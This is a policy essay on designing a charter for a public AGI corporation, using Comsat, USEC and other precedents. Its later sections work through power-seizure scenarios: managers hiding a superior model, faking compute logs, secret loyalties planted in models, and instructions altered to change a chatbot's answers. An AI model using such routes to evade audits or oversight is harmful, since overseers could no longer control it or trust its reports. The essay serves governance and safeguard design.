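Comsat finished its main task early. Congress told it in 1962 to help build a global satellite system, and the system covered the whole world by July 1969. Covell writes in *Comsat Corporation* that the company then struggled for decades to decide what to do next.

Comsat's original business did shrink for reasons outside its control. In 1975 the FCC ruled that Comsat was a utility and restricted its rate of return, and earnings fell from $4.62 a share that year to $3.12 in 1977. Under the permanent Intelsat agreements, Comsat also stopped managing the satellite system in February 1979. Whalen writes in *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure* that Comsat tried and failed for three decades to become more than Intelsat's monopoly sales agent in the United States.

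Some of the new businesses were close to the old one. Marisat, which Comsat started in 1976, provided satellite links to the Navy, shipping companies and offshore drillers, and brought in revenue the company badly needed. Others did poorly. Comsat left a business-communications venture with IBM and the insurer Aetna in 1984 after losing $50 million, and the next year it scrapped plans for a satellite television service it had expected to become a $1 billion undertaking. Forbes wrote that Comsat had spent the profits from its regulated business on new ventures that lost money.

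Fibre-optic cables then threatened the satellite business, and Comsat turned to entertainment. It bought most of the Denver Nuggets basketball team in 1989, part of a hotel video company in 1991 and a film producer in 1994. In 1995 it bought an ice hockey team, the Quebec Nordiques, and moved it to Denver. Entertainment soon supplied nearly 20 percent of Comsat's revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Town*. Comsat's net income fell 77 percent in 1996, to $8.6 million, and new managers then got rid of the entertainment business.

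Comsat had an argument for both Marisat, which was a reasonable adaptation, and its sports teams, which were a failure. RCR Wireless News' *Comsat Demonstrated Diversity with Sports and Video Ventures* reports that the company described the investments as natural because the technologies and contacts it used for telephone calls also served television and video. A charter that only required new businesses to be related to satellites might not have stopped any of these ventures.

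Lockheed Martin agreed in 1998 to buy Comsat for $2.7 billion. Because the 1962 act limited ownership of Comsat, Lockheed planned to buy 49 percent first and the rest only if Congress changed the law, as the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed to Acquire Comsat for $2.7 Billion* explains. Congress changed it in March 2000, and in June the FCC (2000) told Congress that nothing in the 1962 act now prevented a full purchase. The deal closed in August for $2 billion, according to The Washington Times (2000). Four years later, Lockheed Martin (2004) agreed to sell the Comsat General business to Intelsat, by then a private company, for $90 million.

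The sale made sense because the country no longer needed a chartered satellite company. Congress could have reached that point much sooner if the charter had said what should happen once the global system was complete.

Managers of a public AI lab would have their own reasons to keep expanding it. Joseph Pelton, who worked at Comsat and Intelsat, recalls in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025) that regulators let the monopoly utilities of the time earn a profit in proportion to the capital they invested. An AGI corporation would have no shareholders to take its profits, but its executives would gain pay and prestige from its size. If it had signed a ten-year lease on chips, they would also find it hard to argue that the latest model was good enough.

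### The US Enrichment Corporation

The US Enrichment Corporation (USEC) is probably the closest precedent for selling an AGI corporation, because it held a strategic technology that taxpayers had paid to develop. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use. Congress created USEC in 1992 as a wholly owned government corporation to take over the Energy Department's enrichment business, including its plants in Kentucky and Ohio, and prepare it for sale. USEC did quite well as a public body. Government Executive's *Meltdown* (2001) reports that it paid the Treasury dividends of $30 million in 1993 and $120 million in 1996.

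Under the 1996 act that authorised the sale, the government was to seek the highest price consistent with USEC's long-term survival, the continued operation of its plants and a domestic supply of enriched uranium. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) puts the proceeds of the July 1998 share sale at nearly $1.9 billion. Only about $1.4 billion of this came from investors buying shares. USEC borrowed the other $500 million and paid it to the government, which left the newly private company in debt.

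USEC's executives had a personal interest in how the corporation was sold. A rival buyer might have replaced them, whereas a public share offering left them in charge. The chief executive, William Timbers, earned $325,000 before the sale. Afterwards his salary rose to $600,000, and in 1999 he received a $600,000 bonus and share options worth more than $1 million. Ethics rules would normally have kept him out of the decision, but USEC's chairman gave him a waiver. The board kept its minutes secret until labour unions sued for them.

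The sale left USEC with a foreign policy duty. It was the government's agent for buying, over 20 years, 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, diluted for use in power plants. The price was fixed apart from inflation, so when the market fell, USEC was paying more than the going rate. In 1999 it considered resigning as agent unless the government paid it $200 million. The Energy Secretary refused, and USEC stayed. GAO found that USEC was earning less than it had expected on the Russian uranium but not losing money, because it resold the uranium under older contracts at higher prices. The committee that oversaw the arrangement had no plan for replacing USEC.

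Earlier, in June 1999, less than a year after the sale, USEC's board had cancelled its programme to enrich uranium with lasers as commercially unviable, and the government, its former owner, could not stop it. The government had given USEC the rights to the technology. The Energy Department had spent over $2 billion on it according to the Congressional Research Service, or more than $1.7 billion according to GAO. About eight weeks before the sale, Timbers had told the board that each day of delay in privatising the company would delay use of the lasers by a day.

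This may have been sound business, since competitors had doubted the technology all along and a private board owes its shareholders a return. But it left USEC without a complete plan to replace equipment that was nearly 50 years old. There had been some warning in a routine financial filing about a month earlier, which showed spending on the lasers down 44 percent from a year before, according to Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS*.

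Congress and the Treasury had tried to protect the public with conditions on layoffs, plant closures and large shareholdings. USEC said these conditions left it unable to respond to falling prices. But its agreement to keep both plants open until 2005 had an exception if its credit rating fell below investment grade, which happened in February 2000. USEC stopped enriching uranium in Ohio the following year, and the Energy Department set aside $630 million, largely to keep the plant ready to restart.

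USEC completed the Russian agreement in 2013, a considerable success for national security. GAO later reported that USEC stopped all enrichment in May of that year. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 with $1.07 billion of debt and emerged as Centrus Energy, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2026 Centrus signed a $900 million federal contract to rebuild enrichment in Ohio. Nuclear News' *DOE awards $2.7B for HALEU and LEU enrichment* (2026) reports that the Energy Department also gave $28 million to Global Laser Enrichment, which is working on a laser method.

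### A ranked list of purposes

The charter should say which purpose prevails when two conflict. A workable list might read:

1. Keep the corporation's models secure and under human control.
2. Carry out research on the safety of advanced AI and publish it where publication is safe.
3. Develop AGI and offer access to it on equal terms.
4. Cover the corporation's costs over each five-year period.
5. Serve federal agencies, including the Defense Department, as ordinary customers.

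Taken literally, the first purpose would stop the lab from doing anything, because the easiest way to keep a model under control is not to train it. Congress should therefore define that purpose through specific tests, such as the inspector general's certificate before each larger training run. Once the lab passed them, it could pursue the purposes below.

A list of purposes alone would change little, since judges are reluctant to second-guess how a public body balances its aims. The second purpose needs a numerical minimum, so the charter could reserve at least a fifth of the corporation's computing for safety research. Auditors could check this against the chip logs. Managers would be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as safety research, so GAO's technical evaluators should decide what counts. If the corporation had too few good experiments to fill its quota, it should lend the spare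 computing to outside safety researchers.

The charter should also forbid bonuses or budgets that depend only on sales or on the size of the largest model.

### The case against fixed purposes

AI changes too fast for a detailed mission to last. A charter written in 2016 might well have made mastering games the lab's mission, because Google DeepMind had just beaten a champion at Go, and few people would have thought to mention chatbots. Comsat's charter tied it to satellites, but cables later took much of the traffic between countries. A company with a broader duty to provide international communications might have invested in the cables.

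Strict limits can block good ideas along with bad ones. The Postal Service lost money on phone cards and electronic bill payment, and in 2006 Congress barred it from starting new services unrelated to mail. The ban prevented more such ventures but also ruled out experiments such as basic banking at post offices, which might have helped rural customers and the service's finances.

The charter should fix the corporation's aims and leave its methods open, so it should not mention language models, chips or any particular training method. The board could take up an activity the charter did not foresee if six of its nine members voted for it and it notified Congress, but its authority to continue would expire after two years unless Congress extended it by law. The board should have no power to reorder the corporation's five purposes. Congress would sometimes act too slowly and a useful activity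 would lapse, but that would do less harm than letting the board lower the priority of safety on its own during a race with China.

### Limits on side businesses

AGI could do the intellectual work of almost any industry, so nearly every business would be related to the corporation's own. The corporation could design drugs, trade shares or practise law, often in competition with customers who buy access to its models.

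Congress drew a much clearer line for the TVA in 1959, when the act that let it sell bonds also confined its power sales, with small exceptions, to roughly the area it already served. The boundary has lasted because anyone can see on a map whether the TVA has crossed it. An AGI charter could draw a similar line between selling access to models and using them to run other businesses. Under that rule, if the lab's researchers discovered a promising drug, the corporation would license it openly to companies that could test and sell it.

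Some exceptions would be useful, such as letting the lab buy a small software company when it needs the staff. The charter could cap these exceptions at 5 percent of revenue in total, require separate accounts for them, and apply every audit and pay rule to subsidiaries. Separate accounts would show whether the main service was paying for failures elsewhere. The FCC worried about how Comsat's outside ventures might affect the company's Intelsat duties. In 1980 it proposed splitting Comsat in two, but by then the company had been diversifying for five years.

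### A review date

Intelsat offers a good model for a review. Its founders had to replace their 1964 interim agreements with permanent ones, and its governing committee had to set out the alternatives in a report. The committee delivered the report in December 1968, and talks began two months later. Forethought notes that the permanent agreements had to keep certain principles, including a single system open to all states, and to safeguard members' investments. Members therefore knew from the start what they could not lose in the review. The interim agreements stayed in force throughout the four years of talks and ratifications.

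The AGI corporation's permission to spend its receipts would already expire every five years, so Congress could review the corporation's purpose in the same vote. A year before each vote, the board and GAO would each publish a report comparing at least three options: continuing, narrowing the mission and closing down. GAO would report separately because few boards recommend closing their own organizations. If Congress failed to vote, the corporation would face the same freeze on larger models that follows a missed vote on the borrowing cap. The Export-Import Bank faced a similar restriction in 2015, when Congress let its authority lapse for five months and the bank could manage existing loans but not make new ones.

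Five years may be too long if the technology moves quickly. GAO's evaluators should therefore be able to trigger an early review if they find that the corporation has built AGI, or that private labs are selling an equivalent to everyone at a fair price. In the first case the project would have done what Congress asked, and in the second the country might no longer need a public producer. The evaluators would argue about definitions, but Congress would be better off having that argument on a set date than discovering years later that the lab had moved on to other work.

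### Conditions for a sale

Privatisation can work, as it did for Conrail, which Congress formed from bankrupt railways in 1976. The federal government spent about $8 billion on Conrail before selling it to private investors in 1987. The Congressional Research Service puts the sale price at about $2 billion but regards the restored freight network as the real return. However, Conrail ran an ordinary business and did not have to help carry out a nuclear treaty.

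Selling the AGI corporation should require a new act of Congress approving the buyer and the final terms. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1995) advised Congress to require the President's approval of USEC's final sale agreement, which would have been better than leaving it to lower-ranking officials. But an AGI sale would probably end both public ownership and the constitutional rights that users have against the corporation, and one person should not make that decision.

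The charter should prevent a repeat of several things that happened at USEC. Anyone who helps plan a sale of the corporation should be ineligible for a pay rise, bonus or shares from the buyer for three years, with no waivers. The board should publish its minutes before Congress votes on the sale. The corporation should not borrow to increase the government's proceeds. Any public duty that continues after the sale should have its own contract, with a price that moves with the market and a replacement already chosen.

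If the buyer stops work on a safety method or security system that taxpayers funded, the rights and records should also return to the government without payment. Investors would offer less for a company on these terms. The sale should exclude the weights of the most capable models unless the act names them and outside testers find that the buyer can protect them. The buyer could still acquire the customer service business, the data centres and older models that private labs had long surpassed.

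### Closing the corporation

If the charter has no plan for closure, the weights could end up with whichever department moves first. The charter should name the Energy Department's national laboratories as custodian, since they already guard nuclear secrets, and forbid anyone to run the models without a new law. The custodian would keep one encrypted copy and destroy the rest, and GAO's evaluators would verify this, though they could not rule out a stolen copy. Congress should review the remaining copy after ten years. Keeping it that long would let investigators look for hidden instructions if someone later alleged that the lab had planted them.

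Hospitals and other customers would need time to switch to other models, so the corporation should keep running its existing ones for up to a year, unless those models were the reason for closing it. It should dispose of its computing equipment quickly, because the equipment loses value fast. Universities and public research programmes could have the first right to buy equipment or take over leases. The rest would go to auction, with no lab allowed more than a quarter of it. Otherwise the strongest private lab could take over the capacity of its public competitor.

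Staff are harder to place. The government's AI testing centre could offer jobs to the safety researchers, but most would take a large pay cut under ordinary federal rules, so Congress should let them keep their pay for at least two years. All staff should receive the awards they have earned and keep their whistleblower protection. Those who guard the weights should be paid extra to stay until the transfer is complete, because a half-empty laboratory would be an attractive target for spies.

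Closing the corporation safely will cost money when it may have none. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting announced its closure within weeks of losing its federal funding, but unlike an AGI corporation, it had no dangerous technology to protect. An AGI corporation should build up a closure fund from its first year of sales, enough to cover two years of security, audits and wind-down costs. Neither its managers nor its lenders should be able to access the fund.

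## Testing the charter against a seizure of power

A closure plan, like most of the charter, works only if the people running the corporation are willing to follow it. The charter's drafters should therefore work out what would happen if a President, the lab's managers, a few members of Congress or a large customer set out to misuse it, and whether a national project would make such an attempt more likely.

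### The dispute over a single project

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some have failed because too many refused. AI could do much of their work instead. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty that goes undetected while the government and armed forces adopt the model. A small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks.

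Chartering a corporation does not by itself create a single project, because private labs could keep competing with it. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the President might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first, to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. She adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, and takes no position on whether centralising would be wise.

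Supporters of a single project can argue that it would be more secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also end the race between American labs, a race that may tempt them to neglect safety.

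But Forethought doubts that these benefits are large. A single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves. Centralising could also prompt China to speed up its own work, which would make the international race worse.

The main argument for keeping rival labs is that they limit the concentration of power. Rivals have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes labs to sell their best models widely and cheaply. A charter could require a single project to do the same, but Forethought points out that politicians can go back on such a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought was very uncertain, but its best guess was that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

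Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a monopoly run by the United States and eight allies. A monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and the allies would restrain the United States. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing its basic aims would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Allies would have no such power to restrain an American corporation with a monopoly.

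Private labs are not a safe default either, as Ackerman argues. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer responds to calls for nationalisation by arguing that public ownership would replace competition with political decisions and endanger free speech. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the result depends on accountability and on whether people can challenge decisions.

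A corporation that competes with private labs looks much safer than one that replaces them. But it would still own a model that many people might want to misuse.

### A President who wants the model for a campaign

Suppose an election is eight months away and the corporation has the best model in the country. The President fires six of the nine directors and keeps three allies. He then asks for a private version of the model to write attack messages for his party and search federal records for embarrassing facts about its opponents.

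The draft charter fails at this point. Its waiting period begins automatically because fewer than six directors have served for a year, so the corporation can no longer train a larger model. But the President is satisfied with the existing model, and three directors are a quorum for serving customers, including the White House.

Congress could fix this by requiring six votes to supply a private version of the model or change its rules of behaviour, and by suspending both kinds of decision during the waiting period. The three allies could not then lawfully approve the request.

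The President might next try to remove the chief executive. His three allies are too few to dismiss the chief executive but can order a 90-day suspension, which would put the deputy in charge. The charter should allow only one suspension until the board regains its full quorum, so that they cannot suspend the deputy too.

An engineer could report the request to the inspector general on the day it arrived. The inspector general should have to tell the lead committees within 24 hours, the same deadline as for stolen weights. States and employees could ask a federal judge for a temporary order, which might take a few days to get. The judge could block the private version without ruling on the firings, so a long dispute over the President's removal power wouldn't have to delay the order.

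Existing law would help less. The Hatch Act restricts political activity by federal employees, but it exempts the President, who can also dismiss the head of the office that enforces it.

If an election were eight months away, these rules would probably hold until then. But if the Senate supported the President, new directors could take office within months and approve the private version after serving for a year. A President who purged the board soon after his inauguration would therefore control it well before the next presidential election. Directors elected by outside groups could still stop him if the courts had upheld their seats.

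### Managers who keep the best model for themselves

Managers could misuse the lab without replacing anyone. For example, they could finish a model far better than the one on sale, tell the board the new model is still unreliable, and use it to help a politician they favour.

The managers would not need the inspector general's certificate to start using a finished model inside the lab. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal covers this gap with checkpoints before and after a model's initial training, before internal use, and whenever the model gains access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, technical staff would give the board a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority would have to approve it. The charter should add internal use to the decisions that need six votes.

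The managers could still lie in the safety case or train a second model in secret. In 13 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips could do as much computation as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. If the managers diverted only a tenth of the cluster, it would take about 130 days. Either run could finish between twice-yearly audits, so the inspector general should compare the computing logs with declared work every month.

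If the logs contained discrepancies, the inspector general could demand the missing records. If the corporation did not produce them within fifteen days, it would lose its permission to start larger runs. The managers might have the secret model for about six weeks before facing any penalty under the charter, and they would still have it afterwards. Four directors should therefore be able to halt the use of a model as well as its training. Managers might also fake the logs, but the electricity bills would be harder to fake because they come from an outside company.

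Staff may notice an attempt to seize power sooner than auditors do. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technicians order an immediate halt to a training run, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. For less urgent disagreements, a three-person panel would hear the complaint, and a surrogate could present it to keep the employee anonymous.

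Both ideas depend on employees knowing what is going on, but AI could take over much of their work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if AI made research 30 times faster, keeping up might take at least 30 times as many hours of human review. She wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's work. The limit would also keep enough people involved that managers could not easily hide a model from all of them.

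Withholding a model can be responsible. Anthropic said this year that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. But if a model is too dangerous to sell, managers should use it only for testing and defence, and auditors should have the same access to it as managers have.

### Members of Congress who hold back borrowing

Suppose the corporation will run out of borrowing authority in fourteen months. A Senate committee chair privately refuses to schedule a vote until the lab agrees to build a data centre in his state and make its model friendlier to his party.

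The charter schedules the vote at least a year before the money runs out, so the lab has time to refuse. But if Congress never votes, the automatic freeze on larger models helps the senator. Every month without a new model would put the lab further behind its rivals, so the managers might well give in.

One remedy would let any member force a yes-or-no vote, without amendments, if the committee had not acted within 60 days. Congress has used similar procedures for trade agreements and for closing military bases, where local bargaining could otherwise have undermined the result. However, each chamber can set aside its own procedures, so a determined majority could still block the vote even though a single committee chair could not.

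The corporation should also publish, within five days, any request from a member of Congress about building sites, contracts, hiring or the model's answers. The federal energy regulator similarly discloses off-the-record messages about contested cases, including those from members of Congress. This rule would not catch a hint made in private or a favour that managers offered without a request. Any change to the model's answers that altered the published rules would still need six votes.

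The charter should leave Congress free to refuse money if it dislikes how the lab behaves. Congress can write its conditions into the borrowing bill and vote on them in public. A senator abuses the power to refuse money by privately setting a condition that would embarrass them if voters knew about it.

### A military customer that directs the work

A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic shows how a powerful customer may react to a refusal. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. After Anthropic refused its terms, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

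In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government over its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

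A public AGI corporation would probably have a weaker case than Anthropic did. A wholly owned corporation generally cannot claim, as a private company can, that the government punished it for its speech, because the corporation is part of the government. Judges are also reluctant to settle disputes between two bodies that answer to the same President. The corporation would therefore need to rely on its charter.

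The draft charter would force a vote in Congress if defence sales exceeded a quarter of income over two years. The inspector general could confirm from the accounts that sales had passed this limit, but by then the lab might have reorganised its research around weapons. A quarterly report on how much computing each customer's projects used would reveal the change sooner. The defence department could also hide its share by buying through contractors, so the limit should count sales by final user. It should cover private customers too, since a large cloud company could gain similar influence.

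The department might use the Defense Production Act, rather than the market, to put its work first. The charter could exempt the corporation from orders under the act. In a major war Congress would probably waive the exemption, and perhaps should, but each waiver should expire after 90 days unless Congress renews it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of them to stage a coup. This would keep the corporation from becoming the military's only source of AI and limit the damage if somebody had planted a secret loyalty in the corporation's model.

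### Where the safeguards conflict

Requiring more people to agree makes abuse harder but also makes it easier to paralyse the lab. As an invented example, suppose five people must consider each request and decide independently. Each has a 20 percent chance of giving in to an improper demand and a 20 percent chance of refusing a proper one.

| Consents needed, out of five | Chance that an improper demand succeeds | Chance that a proper request fails |
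|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring four of the five people to consent, instead of three, makes abuse much less likely but also blocks a quarter of proper requests. If one President can fire all five, they won't decide independently, and the chances of abuse are far higher than those in the table. The choice of people therefore matters at least as much as the number.

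Forethought describes how Intelsat required fewer votes for some decisions after 60 days of deadlock. An AGI charter could copy this rule for budgets and ordinary contracts, but should not apply it to larger training runs or private versions of the model, because anyone trying to misuse the lab could wait 60 days and then need fewer votes.

Insulating the lab from the President helps an honest chief executive resist the White House, but it also protects a dishonest one. If dismissal takes six votes, a chief executive needs only four loyal directors to keep the job. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the President order an immediate halt to training. This is a sensible compromise because the President could stop dangerous work without directing the lab. He might still use a halt to extract favours, so it should end after 30 days unless the board or Congress extends it.

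Secrecy can protect the model weights from spies, but it can also hide abuses from auditors. The executive branch controls security clearances, so a President could shut out an auditor by revoking one. Members of Congress need no clearance, but few could interpret a training log. Auditors can do much of their work without knowing the encryption keys or the layout of the network. The charter should keep those details secret while guaranteeing auditors the records of who used each model and for what. The team that tests the lab's defences would still need more of the secret details, so its members could be shut out by losing their clearances.

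### Protections that do not depend on the board

If the President or the managers control the board, the remaining protections have to work without the board's consent. Forethought's international plan would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founding countries, if this is technically feasible. Two-thirds of those countries would have to agree to unlock the weights. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch.

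A domestic version could split the encryption key among the board, GAO, a group of state governors, a university and an allied government, so that any three of them could unlock the weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, while two points reveal nothing about the key.

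The organisation that runs the internet's address system uses split custody for a recovery key, so five of seven holders must take part to restore it. No AI lab is known to store its weights this way. Split custody would protect backups and newly finished models, but not a model already in use, because a lab has to decrypt the weights to run it. Kill switches could stop a model in use, but they could also cut off hospitals by mistake, and nobody has tried sharing them among several governments. A court might also object to GAO's key for the reason the Supreme Court gave in *Bowsher*.

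Logs of who uses the model are a more familiar protection. Federal reviewers discovered from the FBI's search records that an analyst had searched surveillance data for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They found this only after the search had happened, so logs protect mainly by deterring people who expect someone to read them. The corporation should send a copy of its logs to GAO every day so that managers could not quietly alter them later. It would first need to remove ordinary customers' conversations, or the logs would themselves become a surveillance system.

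Labs have also published rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's rules require Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But they cover its general models and may not fully apply to specialised ones. Secret instructions can also override published rules. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed within hours because Grok was public, but they would not have seen the same change in a private version. An AGI charter should therefore apply the corporation's rules to every version of its models, including those for the government, and let outside testers check each version.

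Limits on exclusive control would reduce the reward for capturing the lab. Under one of Forethought's proposals, a single project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt and sell its models. Another would require cheap access to models nearly as good as the project's best. A third would require the project to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best, a measure that accounts for better training methods.

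None of these has governed a leading AI lab. The closest precedent is probably a 1956 antitrust settlement that made AT&T license its existing patents without charge. But patents are already public, whereas each lab that received the weights would be another place spies could steal them from.

Restricting the corporation to initial training would also leave it with a few wholesale customers, any of which could gain the influence that the limit on large customers is meant to prevent. People would then get AI from private companies, against which they have no constitutional rights. Cheap access fits a government corporation better, because the corporation could keep serving the public directly. The charter should also forbid the corporation from buying a leading private lab or using government priority orders to take chips from its competitors.
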